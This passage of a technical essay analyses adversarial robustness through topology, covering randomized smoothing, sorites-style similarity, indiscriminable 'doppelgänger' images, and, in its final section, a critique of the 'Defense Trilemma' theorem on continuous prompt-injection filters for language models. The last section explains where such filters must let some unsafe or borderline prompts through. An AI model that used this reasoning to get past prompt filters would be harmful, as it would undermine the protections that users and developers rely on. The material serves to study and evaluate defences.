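With two labels, this simplifies to R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). For σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.64 when p_A is 0.9 and 1.16 when p_A is 0.99.

To prove the two-label case, Cohen and colleagues look for the base classifier that an attacker would like best. Of all the classifiers that give the top label with probability p_A around x, the one that loses the most when the image moves by δ has a flat boundary at right angles to δ. For this classifier, the probability falls to

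Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ),

where ‖δ‖ is the ℓ2 length of δ. The result is above 1/2 exactly when ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A). Since such a classifier is possible, nobody can prove a larger radius from p_A alone.

The formula is another case of dividing a score by its Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues cite a later result that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed probability has Lipschitz constant 1/σ, even if the base classifier is discontinuous everywhere. For the pixel with a cut at 0.5, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, a noisy copy of x is classified as bright with probability Φ((x − 0.5)/σ). Smoothing changes the probabilities near the cut but leaves the cut at 0.5, and the guaranteed radius is |x − 0.5|, the exact distance to the cut.

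The earlier experiments by Sutton and colleagues showed that an image can keep its label under random noise and still be easy to attack. Smoothing is consistent with this because its noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of about 28, more than 40 times the radius of 0.64 in the example. The guarantee also applies only to the vote over noisy copies, so a tiny change may still alter the base classifier's output.

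On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 and 37% at radius 1. The 37% is still well above the 22.4% that Hu and colleagues reached in 2026 with a Lipschitz bound. But nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the guarantee depends on a random sample and has a small probability of being wrong. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same label, we can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p_A is at least about 0.993, which limits the certified radius to 2.46σ. Sampling is also slow. Leino and colleagues needed 0.4 seconds to certify the CIFAR-10 test set with their margin test and over ten hours with smoothing.

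Too low a noise level σ limits the radius, and too high a level hides what the image shows. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore chooses σ separately for each image from a short list. The guarantee is valid only while the chosen σ stays the same, so a second smoothed classifier chooses σ, and the combined radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii. The constancy theorem implies that this second classifier has its own decision boundary unless it always chooses the same σ. The combined radius is zero at any image on that boundary, however clear the image's label may be.

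Sun and colleagues nonetheless improved certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 15.6% at radius 0.5 and 20.0% at radius 0.75 over earlier methods that adapt the noise to the image. Their method takes about 60% more computation than ordinary smoothing. Much recent work, including theirs, first uses an image generator to remove the noise from each copy. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports further gains on CIFAR-10 at radii 0.75 and 1 from adapting the classifier to copies cleaned this way.

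### Acting on a probability

The obstruction returns when someone has to turn a probability into one of a few actions. Suppose a mail program quarantines a message if the probability that it is spam exceeds 0.5, and delivers it otherwise. The rule from message to action is again a map into a discrete set. If messages formed a connected space and the program used both actions, some message would lie on the boundary between them. Raising the threshold to 0.9 would only move that boundary.

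Randomised smoothing has the same problem when it picks the most frequent label. Cohen and colleagues leave the choice undefined if two labels tie for first place, and the guaranteed radius is zero at such a tie. Near a tie, finding the more frequent label also takes more samples. Estimating a probability near 1/2 to within about 0.01 takes about 10,000 noisy copies, and each further decimal place takes a hundred times as many. At an exact tie, drawing more copies cannot settle the choice, so a program limited to a fixed number of copies has to guess or abstain.

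A jump between actions may do little harm if the probabilities are accurate and the threshold is well chosen, because both actions then have the same expected loss at the boundary. The harm arises when a small change to the input moves the probability from near 0 to near 1. A Lipschitz bound can limit how steeply the probability changes.

Some actions can vary continuously. For example, a car can slow down in proportion to the probability that an obstacle lies ahead. The constancy theorem allows the car's speed to depend continuously on the image.

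The program could also choose its action at random, quarantining a message with probability p. If p has Lipschitz constant L, a change of size ε alters the chance of quarantine by at most L · ε. However, an attacker who can resend a message may not need to change it. If a spam message has a 1% chance of delivery each time, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attempts succeeds is about 63%. The program could prevent this by remembering its first decision for each message, but then every message has a fixed action and the constancy theorem applies again.

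## Changing what counts as similar

So far, two inputs have counted as similar if they are close in a fixed distance such as ℓ2 or ℓ∞. These distances stand in for a judgement that the inputs are alike enough to get the same label. A different notion of similarity can make the constancy theorem irrelevant, or make it apply to inputs that seemed too far apart for it.

### Neighbours as a choice

A topology expresses a judgement about which inputs are similar through its open sets. One topology is finer than another, and the other coarser, if it has all the other's open sets and possibly more. A finer topology on the inputs can make more label maps continuous. All label maps are continuous if every set is open, while only constant maps are continuous if the only open sets are the empty set and the whole space. The theorem holds for every connected topology, so its practical importance depends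 on the reasons for choosing a particular one.

A tolerance relation is a set of pairs of inputs judged similar. Every input is similar to itself, and if x is similar to y, then y is similar to x. "Within 8/255 in ℓ∞" is such a relation, and so is "this person cannot tell them apart". A classifier is safe for a relation if it gives the same label to both members of every similar pair. As with ε-chains, if a chain of similar pairs joins two inputs, a safe classifier must give them the same label. Inputs joined by chains form clusters, so a safe classifier that uses m labels exists exactly when there are at least m clusters.

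### Similarity without borderline cases

A relation is transitive if, whenever x is similar to y and y is similar to z, x is also similar to z. A transitive tolerance relation is an equivalence relation. Any two inputs in a cluster are then similar directly, not just through a chain, and a safe classifier only has to give each cluster a single label.

Wang, Gao and Qi (2017), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers Against Adversarial Examples*, describe a case from computer security that fits this pattern. A sandbox opens a PDF file in a virtual machine and records what the file does, such as the network functions it calls. If we count two files as similar when their records are identical, similarity is an equivalence relation, and a classifier that labels the record instead of the file always gives similar files the same label. An attacker can rewrite most of the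 file without changing the label, as long as the behaviour stays the same.

Running every file is slow, so security products often use learned classifiers that inspect files without running them. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which an automated search evaded two such classifiers every time, using a sandbox to check that the altered files were still malicious. They blame the classifiers' use of features unrelated to malice, such as whether the file contains a long comment section.

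Rounding pixel values, discussed earlier, also produces an equivalence relation, with one cluster for each cell. A classifier that sees only the rounded image is perfectly safe for that relation, but how useful this safety is depends on the relation. This one separates images that look the same to everyone if they fall on opposite sides of a cell's edge, so the classifier is still easy to attack.

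### The sorites paradox

Human judgements of similarity usually have borderline cases. Suppose that nobody can see the difference when each colour value in an image changes by at most one intensity level. A sequence of at most 255 such changes can turn any photograph of a cat into any photograph of a dog with the same dimensions. Similarity is not transitive here, because each image looks the same as the next but the first and last look entirely different.

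The sorites paradox, which the Greek philosopher Eubulides of Miletus posed in the fourth century BCE, has the same structure. Taking one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, so taking grains away one at a time should leave a heap even when a single grain remains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* makes it a condition of any such argument that one can construct a suitable series of cases. For images, the chain of 255 steps is that series, and four statements about it cannot all be true:

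- the first image is a cat;
- the last image is not a cat;
- no step in the chain is visible;
- images that people cannot tell apart always have the same label.

If the first three are true, the fourth is false for every labelling that gives each image one label, including one made by people. Somewhere along the chain, the correct label changes between two images that nobody can tell apart. Adding the label "unclear" doesn't help, because the label then changes between the first unclear image and the one before it. So if the inputs include the whole chain, a classifier that always agrees with the reference labelling can't be safe on every indistinguishable pair.

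People may not have a label map, which gives each image one fixed label. Someone who watches the chain from the cat end may still answer "cat" at an image that someone starting from the dog end calls "dog". Their answers would then depend on the order of the images as well as on the image itself, and the theorem would not apply to them. A dataset still has to give each image one label, so its compilers must either choose where in the chain the label changes or leave out the images around that point.

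The philosophers Zach Weber and Mark Colyvan gave a continuous version of the paradox in *A Topological Sorites* (2010). A continuous fade from cat to dog has a last moment before which every image is a cat. If tiny changes never matter, the image at that moment is also a cat, and so are the images just after it, which contradicts its being the last such moment. The earlier proof that the interval [0,1] is connected has the same form. For a classifier, "tiny changes never matter" means that the label map is locally constant.

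Rizza's *Deconstructing a topological sorites* (2013) suggested that the argument may instead support the claim that such paradoxes cannot arise in a "cohesive environment". Applied to classifiers, this would turn the paradox into a proof by contradiction. No labelling that uses two labels tolerates small changes everywhere on a connected space, so the premise that small changes never matter is false on such a space.

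### Images that people cannot tell apart

Kamberov (2025), in *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability*, builds a theory of adversarial examples on this kind of similarity. The relation, indiscriminability, comes from Timothy Williamson, whose argument about feeling cold appeared earlier. Two inputs are indiscriminable to a person at a given time if the person cannot then activate the knowledge that they are distinct. This depends on context, so two images may be indiscriminable despite a large difference if it lies in a region that nobody is attending to.

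A doppelgänger of an image is a different image that is indiscriminable from it. The two are adversarial doppelgängers if a classifier gives them different labels, and a classifier with no adversarial doppelgängers is safe in the sense above. Kamberov calls a classification problem well defined if a safe classifier with the required number of labels exists. If a problem is not well defined, no training method can remove every adversarial doppelgänger.

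For example, Weber's law, a finding of nineteenth-century psychophysics, holds that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a fixed fraction of its size. Suppose that the fraction is 10% and that brightness runs from 1 to 100. Then 49 unnoticeable steps lead from one end to the other, so all brightnesses form one cluster and every division into "dim" and "bright" has adversarial doppelgängers. But if brightnesses between 10 and 12 never occur, nobody confuses the values on either side of the gap. The inputs then form two clusters, and there is exactly one way to divide them in two without adversarial doppelgängers.

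Safe classifiers can be rare even when they exist. For example, there are 2⁴⁹ − 1 ways to divide 50 images in ten clusters of five into two non-empty classes, but only 2⁹ − 1 = 511 of them, about one in a trillion, keep every cluster whole. This proportion does not estimate how often training finds a safe classifier, since training does not pick classifiers at random.

High accuracy does not guarantee safety either. Suppose that images come in groups of 1,000, that nobody can tell the images within a group apart, and that a classifier mislabels one image in each group. The classifier is 99.9% accurate, yet every image has an adversarial doppelgänger.

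Kamberov also proves that above a certain accuracy, all of a classifier's mistakes are adversarial doppelgängers, provided that the correct labelling is itself safe. Suppose that a misclassified image has no differently labelled doppelgänger. Then the classifier also mislabels all the image's doppelgängers, which belong to the same class. If every image and its doppelgängers together have a probability of at least 0.1%, and no class has a probability above one half, the classifier must miss at least 0.2% of the image's class. So if a classifier misses less than 0.2% of every class, every image it misclassifies has a differently labelled doppelgänger. Fixing all of its mistakes would also make it safe, so accuracy and safety do not conflict above that accuracy. For photographs, however, the images indistinguishable from a particular one probably have a tiny total probability, so the required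 accuracy would be extremely close to 100%.

The work's empirical evidence is two pairs of images labelled by the network MobileNetV2. The network labels one of two seemingly identical cat pictures "tabby" and the other "Persian". In the second pair, a standard attack changes the label from "Labrador" to "Weimaraner", but people can easily see the alteration. Kamberov uses this pair to argue that most known adversarial examples are not doppelgängers. The two pairs show that both kinds exist, but not how common either is. Nobody has counted the clusters in a real image collection.

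Kamberov also derives a topology from the relation. For each image, the set of images indiscriminable from it is treated as open. A safe classifier's label map is continuous in this topology, but a continuous label map need not be safe. Suppose four colours form a ring in which each is indiscriminable from its two neighbours but not from the colour opposite. Chains join all four, so a classifier that uses two labels cannot be safe. But a colour's open set and its two neighbours' open sets have only that colour in common, so each colour is an open set by itself and every label map is continuous. Safety therefore has to be checked against the relation, because the topology loses some of the relation's information.

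### Comparing a network's similarity with an observer's

Wang and colleagues compare a classifier's notion of similarity with that of an "oracle", such as a human annotator, on the same inputs. They split the classifier into a step that extracts features and a simple step that turns the features into a label. Two inputs are close for the classifier if their features are close in a distance d₁. The oracle has its own features and distance d₂. The classifier is strongly robust if, with probability near 1, it gives the same label to two inputs that are close for the oracle and have the same correct label.

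Their central theorem states that a classifier whose label map is continuous almost everywhere is strongly robust if and only if its topology is finer than the oracle's. But their formula for "finer" is

d₂(x, x′) < δ₂ implies d₁(x, x′) < δ₁,

where the distances are between the features of x and x′. By the standard definition, which they also give in their appendix, this makes the classifier's topology coarser. If inputs close for the oracle are also close for the classifier, every set that is open for the classifier is open for the oracle. This direction makes sense, because a robust classifier should ignore differences that do not matter to the oracle.

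The order in which one chooses δ₁ and δ₂ also matters. The classifier's topology is coarser only if, for each input x and each δ₁ > 0, some δ₂ > 0 makes the implication true for every x′. The proof by Wang and colleagues instead starts with δ₂ and looks for a δ₁. If no two inputs have features more than 10 apart, δ₁ = 11 works for every δ₂, however the classifier responds to small changes. A useful proof has to start with a δ₁ small enough to keep the classifier's label the same, and then find a δ₂.

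Even with the order corrected, the proof needs one δ₁ that works for all inputs. Wang and colleagues first assume that almost every input has its own radius, but then use a single radius for all pairs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over [0,1] and the classifier changes label at 0.5. Every input except 0.5 has a positive radius, yet about 5.3% of pairs less than 0.1 apart have different labels. Their formula would make this share zero. If the features vary continuously over the whole cube, only a constant classifier has one radius that works everywhere.

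The "only if" half of the theorem is also wrong. Wang and colleagues note that a classifier that gives every input the same label is strongly robust. This is true no matter how many irrelevant features the classifier extracts but doesn't use, which also contradicts their corollary that a single unnecessary feature prevents strong robustness.

The damage from an unnecessary feature depends on how the classifier uses it. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1 and the oracle uses only x₁, so an attacker can change x₂ freely. If the classifier puts its threshold at x₁ + x₂ = 1, the attacker can obtain either label for every x₁ strictly between 0 and 1. If the threshold is x₁ + 0.01x₂ = 0.5, the attacker can switch the label only when x₁ is between 0.49 and 0.5. The practical warning behind the corollary is still sound, because a spam filter that reads words in a font too small for people to see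 gives attackers a feature they can alter at will.

Another corollary states that if the classifier and oracle share the same features, it does not matter which norms they use to measure distance. These norms produce the same open sets, but the same limit on perturbation size can allow very different perturbations under each norm, as with ℓ2 and ℓ∞. Comparing topologies cannot reveal this difference.

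### A radius that shrinks to zero at the boundary

One can also keep the distance and let the permitted change depend on the input. Let r(x) be the distance from x to the nearest input with a different reference label, or zero if such inputs lie arbitrarily near x. The classifier must then keep its label under every change to x smaller than r(x). The reference labelling meets this requirement by definition, even though it uses two or more labels on a connected space. This is consistent with the constancy theorem, which only rules out a nonconstant classifier with a positive radius at every input, because r(x) is zero on the reference boundary.

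An attacker also cannot cross the reference cut by chaining permitted changes. If the cut is at 0.5, an input at 0.3 can change by any amount less than 0.2. An attacker could move from 0.3 to 0.4, then to 0.45, then to 0.475, but the permitted steps shrink as the input approaches 0.5, so no finite number of them reaches it. If the step size were fixed, the attacker would eventually cross the cut, however small the steps.

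Weber's law produces such a radius naturally if zero is a possible input. In Kamberov's supplement, the inputs are the whole number line, and the correct labels are "negative" and "non-negative". A person confuses a positive number x only with numbers between x/w and wx, where w is slightly above 1. Negative numbers work the same way, and zero has no doppelgängers. The clusters are therefore the negative numbers, zero and the positive numbers, so the correct classifier is safe.

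The same example shows how training can raise accuracy and vulnerability together. Let the inputs be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1/2, and let w be 1.1. A classifier that cuts at some ε > 0 instead of at 0 misclassifies the inputs from 0 up to ε. Those between ε/1.1 and ε also have correctly labelled doppelgängers on the other side of the cut.

| Position of the cut, ε | Misclassified inputs | Misclassified inputs with a correctly labelled doppelgänger |
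|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 48.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.74 | 35.2% | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 5.6% | 0.5% |

Moving the cut from 1.5 to 0.74 improves accuracy but more than doubles the share in the last column. Moving it further towards zero raises accuracy and lowers the share. An experiment that stopped at 0.74 would suggest a trade-off that disappears closer to zero.

For a finite set of labelled images, radii can vary as long as the balls around differently labelled images do not overlap:

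r(a) + r(b) ≤ d(a, b) whenever a and b have different labels.

A classifier can then give each ball the label of its centre. Setting each radius to half the distance to the nearest differently labelled image always satisfies the condition. If all images share a single radius, the closest differently labelled pair limits the radius for every image. In the measurements by Yang and colleagues described earlier, the closest differently labelled training images of house numbers are 0.094 apart in ℓ∞, so a common radius can be at most 0.047, even for an image whose nearest differently labelled neighbour is five times as far away.

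These variable radii are only estimates of r(x). A collection contains few of the images that people could label, so the nearest differently labelled image in it may be much farther away than the reference boundary. If the radius is too large, the classifier has to keep a label that people would no longer give. Knowing the right radius everywhere requires knowing where the reference boundary lies, which is what the classifier is supposed to learn.

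### Where a fixed distance misjudges similarity

A fixed ball can exclude images that look the same. For example, suppose the left half of a 32 × 32 picture is black and the right half is white. Moving the edge between them by one column changes 96 colour values from one extreme to the other, so the new picture is at distance 1 from the original in ℓ∞ and about 9.8 in ℓ2. These distances are about 32 and 20 times the usual CIFAR-10 limits, although both pictures show the same thing. A classifier can therefore pass the standard test and still misclassify the shifted picture.

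A fixed ball can also include images that should have a different label. Yang and colleagues found that the closest MNIST training digits with different labels are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞. By the earlier midpoint argument, no classifier, human or machine, can be correct on both digits and robust to changes of 0.37 around each. Researchers usually limit changes to MNIST digits to 0.3, and Yang and colleagues chose 0.1. Both limits avoid this conflict, but an altered digit can change its meaning well before it reaches the midpoint.

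Bartoldson and colleagues estimate, as mentioned earlier, that people are about 90% accurate on CIFAR-10 images attacked at 8/255. A classifier that always agreed with people would then be counted wrong on about one attacked image in ten. Some of these errors may be on images that people also misread before the attack. But the attacks were designed to fool networks. Attacks designed to fool people could probably change their answers on more images within the same 8/255 limit, so their error rate could be higher than 10%.

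### What a network accepts as a cat

If a network separates images in the same ball that people group together, it should also group together some images that people separate. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied images that a network groups with cats although people see only static. For each class, they considered all the images that the network assigns to that class with probability above 0.9. They sampled from this set by starting with random noise and changing it step by step to raise the probability until it passed 0.9.

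They measured how widely the samples spread with the participation ratio,

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where the λs are the variances along the principal directions of the samples. If k directions have equal variance and the others have none, the ratio is k. They also estimated the number of dimensions from the distances between each sample and its two nearest neighbours. For the networks, this second figure is only a lower bound.

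| CIFAR-10 images | Participation ratio | Estimate from two nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | about 10 | about 20 |
| Samples from an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Samples from the most robust networks | about 250 | at least about 150 |

Across 18 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack tended to have regions that were lower-dimensional and farther from random noise. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but a few from the most robust ones were recognisable, including a horse, a dog and a deer from a network with 71% accuracy under attack. The pattern also appeared on ImageNet, where the ratio for an ordinary network exceeded 130,000 out of 150,528 dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. With CLIP, a model that matches images to text, a meaningless string of letters produced a region about as high-dimensional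 as "a photo of a bedroom" did.

Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks cannot become robust until their regions have dimensions closer to those of human concepts. This cannot be literally true, because the regions of robust and fragile networks alike have all 3,072 dimensions. A network's probability is continuous, so the images it gives a probability above 0.9 form an open set, and every non-empty open set in the cube contains a small ball. Robustness requires full dimension, because the region around a photograph must contain a full ball of altered versions. People also accept a cat photograph with faint noise as a cat, so their region has full dimension too. The figure of about 20 describes photographs that occur, which are only a small part of what people would accept.

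The participation ratio largely avoids this objection, because faint noise adds little to the total variance. But the ratio depends on where the search starts. Random noise has a ratio close to 3,072, and if slight changes are enough to make a network confident, the samples keep nearly the same ratio. The figure of 3,060 therefore mainly shows that slight changes to almost any image of random noise can make an ordinary network confident that the image belongs to any chosen class. This is a serious mismatch with human judgement, whatever the region's dimension.

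Some of the fall in dimension may come from a difference in confidence between the networks. Robust networks typically give a probability of only 60% to 70% to photographs they classify correctly, while ordinary networks often give 95% or more. A threshold of 0.9 therefore selects unusually clear examples for a robust network and typical ones for an ordinary network. Setting the threshold separately for each network, for instance at its median confidence on photographs, would help show how much of the fall comes from this difference.

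Salvatore and colleagues also model the region as an ellipsoid placed at random in the cube. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from near zero to 3,072, its expected squared distance from a random image falls from about 500 to about 50. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7.1, which is four times the ℓ2 length of the largest change allowed at 8/255. In this model, high dimension brings the region closer to the image, but not close enough to explain standard attacks.

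## The argument applied to prompt filters for language models

In a prompt injection attack, text that a language model reads contains instructions that make it act against the wishes of its user or developer. One defence is a filter that rewrites each prompt before the model receives it. In *The Defense Trilemma*, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026) extended the connectedness argument to these filters. They proved that on a connected prompt space, no filter can be continuous, leave every safe prompt unchanged and make every prompt it returns strictly safe all at once.

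### The risk score, the threshold and the filter

Let X be the space of prompts. In this setting f is not a label map but a risk score, a continuous function that measures how badly the model behaves when it receives a given prompt. A threshold τ divides the prompts into safe ones, with f(x) < τ, unsafe ones, with f(x) > τ, and those exactly at the threshold. The filter D turns each prompt x into a prompt D(x), which the model then answers. Bhatt and colleagues consider three properties:

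- D is continuous;
- D is utility-preserving if D(x) = x for every safe x;
- D is complete if f(D(x)) < τ for every x.

The theorem is that no filter has all three properties if X is a connected Hausdorff space containing both safe and unsafe prompts. A space is Hausdorff if any two different points have neighbourhoods that do not overlap, which is true of every space with a distance.

The proof first shows that the prompts D leaves unchanged form a closed set. If unchanged prompts converge to a prompt x, then D leaves x unchanged too, because D is continuous. The set contains all the safe prompts, so it also contains every limit of safe prompts.

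The safe region is open because f is continuous. It cannot also be closed, because then the safe prompts and the remaining prompts would be two non-empty open sets that split X. So some prompt z is a limit of safe prompts but is not safe. As a limit of scores below τ, f(z) is at most τ, and since z is not safe, f(z) is at least τ. Therefore f(z) = τ and D(z) = z. The filter passes on z, whose score is exactly at the threshold, so the filter is not complete.

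The constancy theorem already implies that safe and unsafe prompts have a boundary between them. The new step is that a continuous filter has to leave part of this boundary unchanged.

### A filter on the interval [0,1]

Let the prompts be the numbers in [0,1], with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. A utility-preserving filter has D(x) = x for every x below 0.5, so continuity requires D(0.5) = 0.5. Above 0.5 the filter is free to do as it likes, and it can fold the unsafe half back onto the safe half:

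D(x) = x for x < 0.5, and D(x) = 1 − x for x ≥ 0.5.

This filter turns 0.6 into 0.4 and 0.9 into 0.1. It is continuous and utility-preserving, and its output is strictly safe for every x except 0.5. If a score of exactly 0.5 also counted as safe, the filter would have all three properties.

Giving up any one property avoids the conclusion. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a discontinuous filter that maps every x ≥ 0.5 to 0. A filter that maps every prompt to 0 is continuous and complete, but useless. If the space consists only of the points 0 and 1, mapping both to 0 satisfies all three conditions.

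The theorem also depends on the filter leaving safe prompts, or at least their scores, exactly unchanged. Bhatt and colleagues write that the impossibility still holds if the filter may change each safe score by up to ε, but they prove only that some prompt at the threshold still scores at least τ − ε after filtering. That score can be below τ, so the filter can be complete. On the interval, D(x) = min(x, 0.49) is continuous, changes each safe score by less than 0.01, and makes every output strictly safe.

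In more than one dimension, the shape of the unsafe region can force worse failures than letting through a single prompt at the threshold. Suppose that the prompts fill a disc and the unsafe ones form a smaller disc in the middle. A continuous filter that leaves the outer ring unchanged must output every point of the middle for some input. If it missed a point p, pushing every output directly away from p to the rim would map the whole disc continuously onto its rim while leaving the rim in place, which a standard theorem of topology rules out. Some input would therefore still reach the model as the riskiest prompt, though a steep enough filter could confine the inputs with unsafe outputs to a tiny patch.

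### The stronger results and their conditions

Bhatt and colleagues have two further results for spaces with a distance d. Suppose that f has Lipschitz constant L and D has Lipschitz constant K. For the unchanged threshold prompt z and any prompt x,

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · d(x, z).

The filter therefore cannot turn prompts near z into prompts that score far below the threshold. In the folding example, L and K are both 1, so the result for 0.6 must score at least 0.4. It scores exactly 0.4, which is safe. The related claim that a region of positive volume stays within ε of the threshold mostly concerns safe prompts that score just under τ, which the filter is supposed to leave unchanged.

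The other result does imply that unsafe prompts stay unsafe, but it needs a further condition. Let ℓ be the largest change in score per unit of distance along the filter's own moves from x to D(x). Since D(x) is at most K · d(x, z) from z, the filter moves x by at most (K + 1) · d(x, z), so it lowers the score by at most ℓ(K + 1) · d(x, z). Every prompt with

f(x) > τ + ℓ(K + 1) · d(x, z)

is therefore still unsafe after filtering. If any such prompts exist, they form an open set, which has positive volume.

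Some prompts remain unsafe after filtering when the score rises from z in some direction at a rate G greater than ℓ(K + 1). For example, let the score be 5x + y and let the filter change only y, so that G is about 5.1 and ℓ is 1. A step of 0.1 in the x direction adds 0.5 to the score. To compensate, the filter has to lower y by 0.5, which stretches distances about fivefold. If K is below 4.1, the theorem guarantees that some prompts remain unsafe.

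For larger K there is no such guarantee. A large K only weakens Bhatt and colleagues' lower bounds on the remaining risk, although they call the choice of K a dilemma. On the interval with f(x) = x, ℓ is 1 for every filter that changes anything, and K is at least 1 because the filter leaves safe prompts in place. The condition would then require a slope of more than 2, but f has a slope of 1. So in this example the result guarantees remaining unsafe prompts only for the filter that changes nothing.

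The extensions use the same proof. In a conversation, if the assumptions hold at every turn, each turn has its own threshold prompt that the filter leaves unchanged. If the filter chooses its rewrite at random, the expected score replaces f(D(x)) and must be continuous and equal f on safe prompts. The expected score is then exactly τ at some threshold prompt, so the rewritten prompt either always scores τ or sometimes scores higher.

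When a chain of tools follows the filter, their Lipschitz constants multiply, so ten tools with constant 2 have a combined constant of up to 1,024. A larger constant weakens the bound because it allows the chain to move prompts further below the threshold, whereas Bhatt and colleagues take it to mean that longer chains have a wider band of failures. Their theorem also requires the whole chain to return safe prompts unchanged, which most tools do not do.

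### Prompts as text

A written prompt is a finite sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. With a fixed vocabulary and a maximum length, there are only finitely many prompts. As with image files, one can treat each prompt as an open set by itself. Every filter is then continuous, so the theorem rules out none of them. Language models turn tokens into lists of numbers, and the space of all such lists is connected, but someone who types a prompt can produce only the lists that correspond to tokens.

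Bhatt and colleagues reply by proving that a utility-preserving filter that is complete cannot be injective on a finite set, meaning that it must give at least two different prompts the same result. If the filter turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s, then u and s have the same result, because the filter leaves s unchanged.

This does not prevent a filter from being safe. *From Discrete to Continuous*, a web page that accompanies the paper, gives the example of four prompts with scores of 0.12, 0.30, 0.76 and 0.95 and a threshold of 0.5. A filter that replaces the last two with the first is utility-preserving and complete. It loses the information about which prompt the user sent, but a filter that replaces attacks with harmless text is meant to keep that information from the model. Bhatt and colleagues describe this merging of prompts as the way the defence works, and note that any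 log of attacks must record the prompt before the filter changes it.

The web page also claims that one safe and one unsafe prompt in a benchmark are enough for the impossibility to apply to every continuous defence. This claim relies on the Tietze extension theorem, which allows scores on finitely many points to be extended to a continuous function on a suitable larger space. If that space is connected, the extended score equals 0.5 at some point in it, because two of the prompts scored 0.30 and 0.76. The theorem does not show that anyone can write a prompt corresponding to that point, or that a text filter must extend continuously to the points between prompts.

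A finite result closer to the original would use chains of small edits from a safe prompt to an unsafe one. At some edit, the score rises from below τ to τ or above. Suppose that one edit changes the score by at most 0.05, and that the filter's outputs for prompts one edit apart also differ in score by at most 0.05. With τ = 0.5, the safe prompt just before that edit scores at least 0.45. The filter leaves it unchanged, so the next prompt scores at least 0.40 after filtering. This limits how far the filter can lower the next prompt's score, but the output can still be safe. The assumption that one edit changes the score only slightly is also doubtful for language, because adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning of a request.

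### Defences outside the theorem

The paper's introduction lists classifiers that flag prompts, filters on the model's output and systems that rewrite prompts as defences with the structure D: X → X. But its statement of scope excludes discrete classifiers and output filters. It also excludes training the model to be safer, changing its architecture, hard blocklists, human review and thresholds that adapt to the prompt.

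The framework also excludes defences that can refuse a prompt instead of passing it on, according to *Limitations & Counter-examples*, another of the accompanying pages. A filter with access to the exact score could pass on every prompt below τ and refuse the rest. Like abstention in classifiers, this rule is discontinuous at the threshold, but it keeps every prompt at or above τ from reaching the model.

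Real filters only estimate the score, by predicting from the text how the model will behave, so they can misclassify an unsafe prompt as safe anywhere in the space. The trilemma is a separate problem, because it applies even to a filter that computes f exactly. Escaping the trilemma by refusing prompts does not make the estimates more accurate.

A check on the output can avoid part of the problem by looking for something easy to define. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests in which a program searched each response for known secret values before delivering it. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks, while every other defence in the comparison eventually failed. Such a check requires a list of what must not appear, which is possible for a password but not for harmful advice in general.

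Even for filters that the theorem covers, the unavoidable failure may be harmless. *The Engineering Prescription*, also from the accompanying site, recommends choosing τ so that the model's behaviour at the threshold is a polite refusal. If real harm starts at a score of 0.5, a designer can set τ to 0.4, and the prompt that must pass unchanged then scores only 0.4. However, the filter may then alter harmless prompts that score between 0.4 and 0.5.

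*The Prompt Injection Impossibility* (2026), a blog post about defences for the coding tool Codex CLI, interprets the trilemma too broadly, presenting it as one of two formal proofs that prompt injection in AI agents cannot be fully solved. HOL's *Prompt Injection Defense in 2026* correctly calls it a narrower theorem and repeats the list of defences that the theorem leaves open.

### What the computer checked

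Bhatt and colleagues verified their theorems in Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the assumptions. Lean cannot check whether real prompts and filters satisfy those assumptions.

An earlier Lean version of the result about lasting unsafe prompts used the overall Lipschitz constant L in place of ℓ, so it covered only prompts that scored more than τ + L(K + 1) · d(x, z). But f cannot rise faster than L, so no prompt scores more than τ + L · d(x, z). Lean had correctly verified a statement that applied to no prompts. The later version with ℓ can apply to some filters, but checking whether it does requires knowing how the filter moves prompts.

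The code repository, *Geometric Limits of Defense Design*, also states a general result for any filter that preserves utility and has "bounded regularity", which means any mechanism that prevents the set of unchanged prompts from being exactly the safe region. The result follows directly from this broad definition. If the filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged, and the unchanged prompts are not exactly the safe ones, they must include at least one prompt outside the safe region. Whether the result applies to a real filter depends on whether that filter has such a mechanism, and a simple rule that replaces every prompt at or above the threshold does not.

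### The experiments

To compare the theory with real models, Bhatt and colleagues used scores from their earlier study of three language models, which arranged prompts on a two-dimensional grid by features of their wording. With a threshold of 0.5, the average score was 0.93 for Llama-3-8B and 0.73 for GPT-OSS-20B, while GPT-5-Mini never scored above 0.50.

Bhatt and colleagues argue that the condition for lasting unsafe prompts holds for Llama-3-8B, and list its plateau of scores around 0.93 as persisting under a defence. Their argument uses a hypothetical filter that sends each unsafe prompt to the nearest safe one. They estimate G at about 5 and ℓ at about 1, so with K = 1, G exceeds ℓ(K + 1) = 2. However, a filter that works as described leaves no prompt above the threshold, so the estimates cannot all be right. The error is probably in ℓ. The shortest way across a smooth boundary is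 the direction in which the score changes fastest, so where the slope is 5, ℓ must be about 5 or more.

They count GPT-5-Mini as a case where the theory correctly predicts no impossibility, because none of its prompts scores above 0.5. But the proof needs only one prompt that is not strictly safe. If the model's highest score was exactly 0.50, the proof also applies to a continuous version of its scores, and a filter would have to let through a prompt with that score.

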